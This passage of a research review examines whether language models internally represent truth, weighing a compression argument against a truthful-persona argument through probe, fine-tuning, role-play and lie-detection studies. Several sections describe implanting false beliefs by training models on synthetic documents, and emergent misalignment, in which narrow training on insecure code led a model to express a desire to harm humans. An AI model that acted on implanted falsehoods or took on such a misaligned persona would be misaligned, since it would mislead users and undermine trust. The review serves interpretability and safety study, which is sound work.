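Fine-tuning on true answers made the model much more truthful on TruthfulQA, fine-tuning on false answers made it much less truthful, and fine-tuning on ordinary questions gave no improvement. True answers also helped on categories that Joshi and colleagues had left out of the fine-tuning, such as misconceptions or specialised subjects like law and health. About 160 questions worked as well as about 650, and putting 20 examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, also raised truthfulness substantially. Joshi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes the model act as the truthful persona whatever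 persona it would otherwise have inferred. This would explain why so few examples are enough, since the model would already have the persona and need only to use it.

The BigBench results support only half of that conclusion. True answers raised truthfulness on BigBench by 5 points, or about four questions out of 83, with margins of error of about 10 points either way. By the same human grading, the gain on TruthfulQA was 26 points. But false answers lowered truthfulness on BigBench by 23 points, so the tendency to give false answers did transfer.

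Much of this pattern could come from a simpler rule, which is to reject the question's premise. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false premise and that "no" is often the right answer. A model could learn this rule from a few examples, and it would work in every category of TruthfulQA, including the ones left out. It might help little on a test written in another way. Fine-tuning on false answers could instead teach the model to go along with whatever the question suggests, which would make it do worse on any test about misconceptions. The small gain on BigBench is what one would expect if the premise rule explained more of the improvement than the persona did.

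Alpaca is also an imperfect test of an argument about learning to predict text. Its instruction training had already taught it to answer as a helpful assistant, which could have given it a general tendency towards true answers. Joshi and colleagues didn't run these experiments on a base model.

### An arithmetic world with invented authors

To control what the training text contains, Joshi and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on equations written by invented authors. Each equation has the form

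a | x op y = z

where a is a token that names the author and op is an invented operator. Every operator has two meanings, for example addition and subtraction, and the experimenters chose at random which of the two to call true. With those meanings, 3 op 2 equals 5 if the author uses the true one and 1 if the author uses the false one. A truthful author uses the true meaning of an operator between 80% and 100% of the time, and an untruthful author uses it at most 20% of the time.

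One experiment tested whether probes trained on half of the operators could predict, for the other half, whether the model's next answer would be true. The probes did better when two authors were truthful about every operator and two were untruthful about every operator than when each author was truthful about a different set of operators. In the second case, the results also varied more from run to run.

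The other experiment tested whether truthfulness carries over to an operator on which the model has never seen a particular author. Authors A, B and C wrote equations with all four operators, while D, E, F and G used only the first three. The table shows which meaning each author mostly used for operators 1 to 4, in that order. (E and F, which I leave out of the table for brevity's sake, mixed true and false meanings.)

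| Author | World with a truthful group | World without one |
|---|---|---|
| A | true, true, true, true | true, true, false, false |
| B | true, true, true, true | false, false, true, true |
| C | false, false, false, false | false, true, false, true |
| D | false, false, false, unseen | false, false, false, unseen |
| G | true, true, true, unseen | true, true, true, unseen |

In the world with a truthful group, the model predicted that G would use the true meaning of the fourth operator and that D would use the false one. This pattern did not appear in the other world, where the model tended to predict the false meaning for G. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to G's resemblance to A, who agrees with G on the first two operators and uses the false meaning of the fourth.

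The design also distinguishes this result from a majority vote. In both worlds, two of the three authors who use the fourth operator mostly use its true meaning, so about 63% of the training equations with that operator are true. A model that followed the most frequent answer would have given both D and G the true meaning in both worlds, but the trained model's predictions depended on which authors were alike.

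To examine how the model arrives at its answer, Joshi and colleagues then trained two probes on its last layer in the world with a truthful group. Before the model had completed its answer to an equation, one probe predicted the true answer and the other the false one. For the fourth operator, the true-answer probe was right 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the author, and the false-answer probe 79% to 96%. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached at most 48%. The model therefore seems to compute both answers for every author and select one according to the persona. If large models do the same, fine-tuning for truthfulness only has to change the selection, which would be consistent with how few examples Alpaca needed.

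This result may depend partly on how the equations were written. Every author sometimes uses the other meaning, so a model must give both answers some probability to reach a low loss, and its last layer has to represent both. If each author always used the same meaning, training would put less pressure on the model to keep the second answer.

Joshi and colleagues list further differences between their data and real text. Each author has its own token, whereas a language model reading real text has to infer the author from the writing. The truthful authors agree on nearly every operator, unlike real truthful authors. Each operator's two meanings are also equally hard to compute, so the experiment can't show whether true answers are simpler than false ones, as one would expect from the compression argument.

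### What makes a group the truthful one

In the arithmetic world, the labels "true" and "false" are arbitrary. The experimenters picked the true meanings at random, so they could swap the two labels on every operator without changing a single equation. The authors they had called truthful would then be the untruthful ones, but the model would learn exactly the same grouping of authors.

The same ambiguity arises when one scores sources by how well they agree, and the usual solution is to assume that most sources are better than chance. The persona argument needs a similar assumption. It explains how a model could apply the same distinction between two groups of authors to different subjects, but a probe for that distinction detects truth only if one of the groups is in fact right.

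Several features of real text could help a model tell truthful authors from untruthful ones. True answers are consistent with one another and have consequences in other text, as in the compression argument. Truthful authors may agree with one another more than untruthful ones do, since there are many ways to be wrong. Joshi and colleagues also mention the possibility that fact-checking sites label a few statements as true or false and a model extends those labels to authors who make similar statements.

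Shared style makes the grouping possible, but if formal prose is the main feature that truthful authors have in common, a model may come to represent formality and so classify well-written falsehoods as true. Joshi and colleagues take no position on which features define the group. They acknowledge that without knowing these features, and whether they are spurious, one can't conclude that models have robustly learned the concept of truthfulness. But they regard the transfer of truthfulness to new questions as evidence that the features are at least somewhat meaningful.

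### From truthful authors to the Assistant

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, apply the idea of personas to chat assistants. They propose that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with. They present this as an idea that others had discussed before them.

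The account includes a view of what fine-tuning does. Given a training example with input x and output y, one should ask what sort of character would write y in response to x, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. In its strict form, the view treats fine-tuning as roughly equivalent to Bayes' rule:

P(h | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, h) × P(h | x)

where h is a hypothesis about who is writing. A true answer to a question that invites a misconception is more probable if the writer is careful. Training on such answers therefore raises the weight of careful writers, and the model answers other questions as a careful writer would. This is what Joshi and colleagues proposed for Alpaca. Marks and colleagues think that the strict form is somewhat too strong for the evidence, although they find the general picture useful.

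Their main evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code in response to simple requests began to express a desire to harm humans. Training on the same outputs did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because writing it on request is not a sign of malice.

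Marks and colleagues also describe evidence from inside models. Researchers studying emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o found a feature in its activations that strengthened or suppressed the bad behaviour. It was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Another group found directions for traits such as "evil", sycophancy and a propensity to hallucinate. A third found an axis with the Assistant at one end, close to helpful professionals, and the same axis in the base models the assistants were trained from.

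These findings support the first part of the persona hypothesis more directly than the question probe did, because they show that models represent kinds of character and that these representations affect the output. They don't show that a truth direction is one of those representations. Marks and colleagues also warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence for their account look stronger than it is.

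In one of their examples, a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The writer may know the correct figure and intend the mistake, or may be mistaken too. To produce the intentional kind of error, a model needs the correct figure as well as a representation of the character. So a model that represents personas still needs a record of facts, and it might keep that record unchanged while it writes as someone who is wrong.

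### Role-playing people from the past

One way to test this is role-play, which changes the apparent author but not the facts. If a truth direction tracks what the current author believes, a model playing Aristotle should represent "The Sun orbits the Earth" as true. If it tracks the facts, or what careful authors in general would write, the role should make little difference.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* ran this test on Llama 3.3 70B and repeated part of it on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. It used ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five generic characters, such as a Renaissance adviser. For each character, a Claude model wrote 120 false statements the character would have believed and 120 false ones on similar topics that the character would have rejected. One of the statements Darwin would have believed was "The luminiferous aether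 transmits light waves."

The simplest way the experimenters induced a character was to describe it in a prompt. They also fine-tuned a copy of the model for each character on 300 answers written in that character's voice. In a more thorough method, Open Character Training, they wrote down the character's outlook, trained the model to prefer responses that fitted it, and then trained it further on the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, they produced emergent misalignment by training a model on bad medical advice.

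They measured the truth readings with a probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. To test how firmly a model held to a false claim, they had it assert the claim and then told it that many experts disagreed. In another test, they asked it a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

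| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows use different statements. The first two use beliefs of the character's era, and the third uses harmful falsehoods, which for the probe reading included denials of historical atrocities. The shift for Open Character Training was larger, 0.20, when the experimenters measured it at a deeper layer and relative to false claims the character would have rejected.

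Role-play changed the output far more than the truth readings. With only a prompt, Llama identified itself as the character every time, and the fine-tuned models did so 98% of the time. Yet after fine-tuning, the readings for claims the character would have believed had moved only a twentieth of the way from false to true. When challenged, the models also gave up most of these claims, although they defended 65% of the true statements that people of the era accepted. They defended only 0.5% of the false statements the character would have rejected, so they did distinguish the character's beliefs from other falsehoods.

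This counts against the view that a truth direction only records what the current author believes. It is compatible with the original persona argument, in which the direction marks what a truthful group would write, because a model can represent that careful modern authors reject the aether while it writes as someone who accepts it.

The experimenters trained the probe for an era's beliefs, which was almost at right angles to the truth probe, to distinguish false claims a character would have believed from those the character would have rejected, and it was 95% accurate. The truth probe gave the two kinds of claim similar scores, −1.10 and −0.97, well below the +0.41 it gave true statements accepted in the era.

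However, the two kinds of false claim may differ in more than who believed them. The instructions for the first kind asked for superseded theories and genuine misconceptions, while those for the second asked for a mixture that included fabricated historical events. A probe could use this difference to tell many of the claims apart, so the 95% result doesn't establish that the model represents Darwin's beliefs as such.

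Deeper training moved the truth readings more. After Open Character Training, models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. In the emergently misaligned Llama, the truth direction had rotated to a cosine of about 0.58 with the original (1 would mean the same direction), compared with 0.97 after fine-tuning on answers in character. Yet the misaligned model gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open-ended questions.

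The paper suggests that role-play selects a character the model already has, while emergent misalignment changes the model's outlook. On Marks and colleagues' account, emergent misalignment also selects a character. Both accounts could be right if role-play leaves the Assistant in place behind the character, while emergent misalignment changes the Assistant itself. The truth readings would then follow the Assistant's beliefs rather than those of the character it is playing. Neither paper tested this directly.

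### Characters who deny facts

In the experiments with historical figures, the model only read the statements, which appeared in the user's part of the conversation. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had models produce the falsehoods themselves. They wrote prompts for 15 characters who deny facts, among them a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each character got about 100 yes/no questions on which its beliefs conflict with the facts. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered every question both in character and as an ordinary helpful assistant.

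A probe can separate these answers without detecting truth, because every false answer follows a character prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. To remove this clue, von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers after the character prompt, where the true answer doesn't fit the prompt.

They evaluated eight probes from earlier work and added tests for three things that a probe might detect instead of truth. The first was the probability the model assigns to an answer. The second was what the current character believes. For example, a prompt might state that Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express that belief. The third was whether an answer follows instructions. For example, when a prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the correct answer "(13)" broke the instruction and the wrong answer "[11]" followed it.

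The table gives AUROC scores on Llama for some of the probes. In the last two columns, a score near 1 means the probe follows the truth, and a score near 0 means it follows the character's belief or the instruction.

| Training data for the probe | Answers after separate prompts | Both answers after the character prompt | Truth against the character's belief | Truth against instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
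| Simple statements, plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Simple statements, chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Several probes that looked good with separate prompts did worse than chance once both answers followed the character prompt. This may be because nearly all the earlier probes scored answers that obeyed the instruction higher than correct answers, as the last column shows. For example, if the prompt asks the model to play a flat-earther, the claim that the Earth is flat is false but follows the instruction. In ordinary training data, true answers usually also follow the model's instructions, so a probe can learn either property.

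The character's belief had less influence. The probe trained on simple statements in chat format scored 0.79 on that test, so it mostly followed the truth and partly the character's belief. Only one of the earlier probes followed the character's belief completely, and it also gave reversed results on the answers after separate prompts, scoring 0.20.

The new probe is also trained on simple statements, but von Klinski and colleagues added questions for which the prompt told the model to give the wrong answer, so that truth and obedience were no longer linked in the training data. The probe's perfect scores on the last two tests are unsurprising, since the researchers designed the training data to remove such confusions. Its scores on the characters are more informative, because the training data included no flat-earthers or astronomers. Across all three models, its AUROC never fell below 0.90,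 whether or not the two answers shared a prompt.

So the models' activations still separate true answers from false ones when the models write as characters who deny the facts. A representation of only what the current character would assert could not produce this result. The probe was least accurate on the fictional characters, for whom a claim can be false in reality but true in the story. That fits the earlier finding that probes trained on facts about the world also classify statements that are true in *The Lord of the Rings* as true.

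The new probe may detect the facts, or it may detect what the assistant would say. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as the default assistant, and they kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly. The facts, the experts' view and the assistant's usual answer therefore agree on every question, so we can't yet tell which one the probe detects. If it detects what the assistant would say, the truth signal would be an inference about an author after all, though not the one currently speaking.

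Both role-play studies used models that had been trained as assistants, so neither can separate these possibilities. A base model has no default Assistant persona to return to, so if its truth reading persisted when the character changed, that would be stronger evidence that the reading doesn't depend on that persona. The reading could still reflect what careful authors in general would write.

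## Predictions and tests where truth and majority belief part

The table compares the two arguments in five cases where authors get something wrong or have not written about it. Each entry gives what a model's signal for "true" should follow and the main reason.

| Case | Compression argument | Truthful-persona argument | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered, independent errors | Truth, because one shared record is shorter than a list of every author's answers | Truth, because authors who tend to be right agree with one another | No, both predict truth |
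| A popular misconception that well-informed authors reject | Majority belief, unless the fact helps to predict enough other text | Truth, because authors who are right on other subjects reject the misconception | Yes, for facts with few consequences |
| An error that the experts of the day share | Majority belief, unless other text records enough that contradicts it | Majority belief, because no author in the reliable group states the truth | Only where contradicting evidence is plentiful |
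| An error confined to sources that look authoritative | Truth, because most other text agrees with it | The error, because its authors resemble the truthful group | Yes |
| A question nobody has written about | Truth, if the answer follows from stored facts | No prediction, because there is no author's answer to learn from | Yes, if the answer follows from stored facts |

Under the compression argument, a model can represent a fact that nobody has stated, but only if the fact's consequences appear in text often enough that storing it saves more bits than it uses. Under the persona argument, someone must have stated the fact, and the model must recognise that author as reliable.

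The compression and truthful-persona arguments make different predictions about the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The truth about it has few consequences in other text, so correcting the record takes extra bits (nearly 6 per myth in the 286-bit example) and saves almost none. Compression therefore gives a model little reason to represent the myth as false. But doctors who reject the myth are right about many other medical questions, so a model that groups authors, as the truthful-persona argument proposes, could mark it as false.

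Correcting an error that experts share takes more bits than correcting a popular one. If experts are wrong on only one question in a thousand, listing the exception takes about 11.4 bits. The true answer must then help to predict 22 details in other text before storing it saves anything, twice as many as for a popular myth. Continental drift might meet that condition. In 1930 most geologists believed that the continents don't move, but published work described matching coastlines and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic. Text from 1930 contains few clues that a bacterium causes many stomach ulcers, so both arguments predict that a model trained on it would represent the majority belief about ulcers.

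General relativity suggests that the condition is hard to meet. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) summarises an argument by Zahavy that Newtonian physics faced no decisive empirical crisis when Einstein began his work, so his idea did not come from compressing data. Zahavy traces the idea to Einstein imagining an observer in a falling elevator. Astronomers knew of one anomaly, a slow drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory left unexplained, but a predictor can store one odd figure in far fewer bits than a new theory of gravity. Zahavy's argument is about how someone finds a theory, though. A predictor might still favour a better theory that a few authors had already proposed.

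If an error appears only in sources that look authoritative, and most other text gives the right answer, a model can compress the text more by storing the right answer. The persona argument predicts that the model will accept the error, because the sources' sober style and accuracy on other subjects make them look reliable. In the experiments with invented newspapers and novels, enough contradicting text reversed a model's preference for the formal source, but other text would rarely contradict a site that is accurate except for one error.

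A model that stores a single north-to-south ordering of 45 cities can work out which of any two is further north, even if no text compares them. A persona supplies an author's habits but not the answer, so the model still needs the ordering to predict what a careful author would write about the two cities.

### Misconceptions as models grow

Lin and colleagues found in 2021 that larger models were less truthful than smaller ones. But *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy on TruthfulQA rose with size within every model family it tested. The smallest models did worse than random guessing. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights, got 22.4% right, while guessing would get roughly 26%. The gap is small, about two standard errors if the test used all 817 questions, but it suggests that popular wrong answers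 drew the model away from the right ones.

The larger models did better because they were right more often, not because they became more cautious. Their median stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100% at every size, on TruthfulQA and on a set of school science questions. At a given size, their confidence needed much more correction on TruthfulQA's misconceptions than on the science questions, so a model that repeated a myth was typically as sure of it as of anything else.

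*Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) used vectors that the feed-forward layers add to a network's activations to pick the true answer. On tests that include TruthfulQA, the method was more accurate in larger models, with 78.4% in Gemma-2-9B against 70.3% in Gemma-2-2B, and 70.2% in Llama-2-13B against 66.0% in Llama-2-7B. It beat choosing the most probable answer in every model tested, so the internal signal contains information beyond the probability of the text.

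The smallest models' results fit the compression argument as developed in the twenty-author example. The popular answer takes less space to store and the truth needs an extra entry, so a model with very little capacity keeps the myth, while a larger one has room for the correction. This counts against the simpler idea that a shortage of capacity pushes a network towards truth. The persona argument also fits the improvement in larger models, since they may be better at recognising careful writers, and careful writers have published a correct answer to every TruthfulQA question.

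There are also more ordinary explanations. Those Gemma and Llama models had further training as chat assistants, and asking a model to state its confidence suits assistants better than base models. TruthfulQA's answers may also be in the training text, since *HalluLens* (2025) describes the benchmark as one of the most cited tests of factuality.

A sharper test would use base models of several sizes and rank the misconceptions by how much other text the true fact affects. The compression argument predicts that the more text a fact affects, the smaller the model needed to get it right. The persona argument predicts no such order among misconceptions that reliable authors reject equally often.

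### Claims implanted through documents

Experimenters can create a disagreement between truth and majority belief by implanting false claims in a model, as in *Believe It or Not*. They described each claim in several paragraphs about a world where it is true. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, each about 500 tokens long. The experimenters trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

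They sorted 24 false claims into four classes by how plausible the model would find them beforehand:

| Class | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training text |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Some news reports |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Background science, on inspection |
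| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic physics |

The trained models treated all but some of the egregious claims much like ordinary knowledge. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F used that temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and the figure affected its estimate of a bakery's equipment budget. Belief in the claims fell only slightly when the experimenters told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In a four-turn debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions, the trained models mostly held their position and often argued back. In a version of the experiment with Qwen 3 32B, letting the model think for up to 1,200 tokens had a negligible effect on its belief in the claims.

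The egregious claims were more brittle. The model trained on the inverse cube law applied it to physics problems, but it identified the law as false when asked to find the error in a passage that used it.

The experimenters took the internal readings with a standard probe, which they trained on the model's layer 35 activations for 200 multiple-choice answers about general knowledge. They counted a claim as implanted when the probe labelled the false answer true and the correct answer false. Most claims outside the egregious class met this criterion.

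But it also happened when the experimenters left the weights unchanged and put the claim in the system prompt, the instructions a chat model receives before a conversation starts. The prompted models often gave up the claim under questioning, so a standard probe can classify a claim as true even when the model will soon abandon it. The probe's output seems to depend on what the current text treats as given, at least when the prompt asserts the claim outright rather than just describing a character, as the role-play prompts did.

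*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combined prompting with training on documents. It trained models on 200 to 500 documents per claim, with the claim in the system prompt, to teach them to treat such prompts as fact. This worked better than prompting a model without this training, but the models still gave up the belief after several turns of push-back. Models trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim resisted push-back better.

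A stricter probe gave more mixed results. *Believe It or Not* implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and added 20 non-implanted subjects. It then trained probes on 59 of the 60 subjects to tell true from false, counting the implanted falsehoods as false, and tested them on the remaining subject. If any direction separates implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge across subjects, this procedure should tend to find it. The procedure succeeded for most claims but failed for every event after the cutoff and for three of the five events before it.

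The probe may have succeeded by detecting traces of the synthetic documents' wording rather than disbelief, because those documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. The experimenters also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into more readable features, and found that the probe relied partly on a feature for hypothetical scenarios and partly on one for how normal a text seems.

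The probability that the original model gave to a false answer predicted how well the false claim took hold, with an r² (the share of variation explained) near 0.6 on most measures. This fits the compression argument, since a false law of gravity conflicts with much of what the model already stores, while a false claim about one golfer's career decision conflicts with almost none of it. But the result would be explained equally well if the model accepted claims that were already somewhat familiar, without comparing how much storage each would need.

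In the second comparison, the experimenters kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts had generated them. Greater variety barely affected answers to direct questions about a claim but greatly improved the model's use of the claim in questions that didn't mention it. The compression argument predicts something like this, because a fact that helps to predict many kinds of text is worth storing once in a form that works for all of them. This is the strongest support for the compression argument among the evidence from implanted claims, although variety might also help because the model sees the claim in contexts closer to the test questions.

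The third comparison varied the sources. The experimenters rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous, invented, or missing, and this made no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents vaguer. If the persona argument is right, a model should accept a claim more readily from a well-known institution than from nobody in particular. The lack of any difference between sources is only weak evidence against the argument, because the implanted documents all agreed with one another. A model has most reason to weigh sources when they conflict, as the tagged definitions did with the questions and answers in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment.

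Training order also limits what implanted claims can test. Between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, were enough to implant the more plausible claims. That is a tiny part of what a large model reads in pretraining, so if the model simply found the shortest code for everything it had read, these documents should rarely outweigh established knowledge. But later training moves the weights to fit new documents whether or not they agree with the old ones, and neither argument addresses this.

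### One truth direction in four incompatible worlds

The standard probes above were fitted on models that had already learned the false claim, so the training might have changed the probe as well as the model's representation of the claim. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) avoided this by fitting a truth direction on the original model and applying it unchanged to the same model after further training.

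Kumar and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of 12,358 documents, each set giving a different account of why people use AI assistants. In the first set, analysts had found that most users want to help others, and in the second, that most want to exploit others. In the third, most users were pursuing their own legitimate goals, and in the fourth, they were just trying to complete a task. The four sets used the same scenarios and genres, and any bylines and outlet names were also the same. At most one of the four accounts can be true of real users.

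Kumar and colleagues used the method of Bürger and colleagues to fit the direction on statements about cities and Spanish translations, along with their negations. In each trained copy, claims from that copy's own world scored as more true than claims from the other three worlds. The result also held when they negated the claims.

The copies also endorsed their worlds in conversation. Their estimates of why people use assistants differed according to their training even when a system message stated that the model had been trained on false information. When documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the tokens in the further training, the model endorsed the world they described 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone.

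These results make it very hard to hold that the direction tracks the facts independently of the text, because the direction was fixed and the readings still changed with the documents each copy had read. The bylines and outlets matched across worlds, so the copies can only have differed because of what the documents asserted. The compression and truthful-persona arguments both predict this result, since a world in which journals, newspapers and policy briefs all agree is like an expert error that nothing contradicts. The design can't separate the two arguments because no world contained a disagreement between reliable and unreliable authors.

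Familiarity is again the main rival explanation, because each copy was trained on thousands of sentences close to the test claims. The negation check weakens the simplest version, in which the direction only measures how familiar the subject is, since a claim and its negation mention the same things. Kumar and colleagues also told the model that wrote the documents not to make the point by contrast or denial, so the copies had little chance to memorise the negated sentences as wrong. But the direction might still track which statement is typical of the training documents, which is the majority belief within them.

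Kumar and colleagues mention work by Mayne and colleagues in which models adopted claims that the training documents marked as false. Models did much the same in *Believe It or Not*, despite the disclaimers. These results are awkward for both arguments because they suggest that repetition can partly explain why models adopt a claim.

### Models that have read only old text

A language model can be trained only on text from before a given year. If the filtering works, its training data contains none of the later corrections to that period's mistakes. Testing the model on the errors of past experts is then closer to a natural experiment, and the model comes from ordinary pretraining rather than from editing a finished model.

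In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model, Talkie-1930, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They measured its surprisal on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*, in bits per byte, which is the code length from the compression argument divided by the length of the text. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

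Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found the same kind of rise with TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model they trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. They used 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. The curve for Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data covers all of these periods, was comparatively flat.

Both arguments lead us to expect this rise. Old text doesn't determine who will win a later election, so neither a compact record of the facts nor a careful author writing in 1913 would supply the answer. Surprise is also an imprecise measure, because descriptions of later events contain new names and words, which increase surprise even if the model could have foreseen the events themselves.

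Experiments with a Classical Chinese model give a further reason for caution, because they show that a model's surprise at historical text follows how much it has read about each year. In *Lüshi-1840* (2026), surprise at a chronicle of Chinese history began to rise before the model's 1840 cutoff, because the court records that dominate its later training text stop in 1820. Surprise also rose in models without that cutoff, including a GPT-2 whose training collection contained one of the test texts.

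Training on old text produces something like the period's own view. *Chronologic* (2026) scored models by the probability they assigned to authentic answers to questions about the past, and the base version of Talkie-1930 came first in every category. Some models trained mostly on modern text did worse than chance on tasks with long answers. The paper attributes this to style, because such a model can assign a higher probability to a modern answer than to an authentic one, whatever either answer says. So Talkie's lead comes partly from matching the period's prose as well as its beliefs.

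Models invent fluent answers to questions that their training text doesn't cover. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) asked a model trained only on Classical Chinese about modern terms. The model explained the internet in terms of Qing dynasty manufacturing quotas and Bitcoin in terms of Zhou dynasty jade rituals. Every reply was grammatical and completely wrong. Neither argument predicts truth here, since the correct answers don't follow from anything in the model's text, but the replies show that a model can easily imitate period style without knowing the facts.

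A more telling test is whether such a model can make a discovery absent from its training text. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues suggest similar tests with Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, but report no results. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) notes that the Machina Mirabilis project has attempted Hassabis's test, and recommends giving the model the observations physicists had before relativity, along with constraints that a consistent theory must meet, and checking whether it invents similar principles.

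A model that passed that test would have derived relativity with help from the observations in its prompt. That would be impressive, but it wouldn't directly test the compression argument, which implies that training alone would lead the network to represent the better theory before anyone prompts it.

When later text leaks into a model's training data, its successes are harder to interpret. Levine and colleagues found that Talkie-1930 knows some details of the Second World War and the United Nations because their filter missed some documents. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* states that the standard version of GPT-1900, another model of this kind, was trained on some text from after 1900. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses from their scanned books and still consider complete removal difficult. Since leaked text makes a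 model seem better at anticipating later knowledge than it is, a failure to anticipate that knowledge is better evidence than a success.

A failure would also be hard to interpret, because these models are weak. On an easy set of school science questions, TypewriterLM answered 43.3% correctly and Talkie-1930 answered 55.8%, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. Some of the questions presuppose modern knowledge, however. Talkie can write a few Python programs after seeing examples, which shows some ability to go beyond its training text, but all its correct programs are single lines or small changes to an example.

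Current frontier models avoid the weakness because scientists keep publishing after each model's cutoff. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tests whether models can predict results that appeared after their cutoff, and automatically checks for answers that name something only later text could have mentioned. It finds that models that reason well about science don't reliably forecast its results. Earlier text leaves the outcomes of many such experiments open, so a poor forecast doesn't show that the model failed to represent facts that its text did determine.

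None of these studies tests a truth signal on the errors of past experts. Levine and colleagues and Luo and colleagues report the probabilities of texts and the models' answers, but no measurements of truth from the activations. One could fit a truth direction in Talkie-1930 on statements that nobody disputed in 1930, then test it on the claims that Africa and South America were once joined and that a bacterium causes many stomach ulcers, both of which most experts of the time would have rejected. If the compression argument is right that truth leaves usable traces, the continents claim should look truer than the ulcer claim, because much more of the training text fits it. The persona argument predicts that both will look false. The test would also need to control for familiarity, because Alfred Wegener and his supporters had already argued for the continents claim in print, and far fewer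 authors had argued for the ulcer claim.
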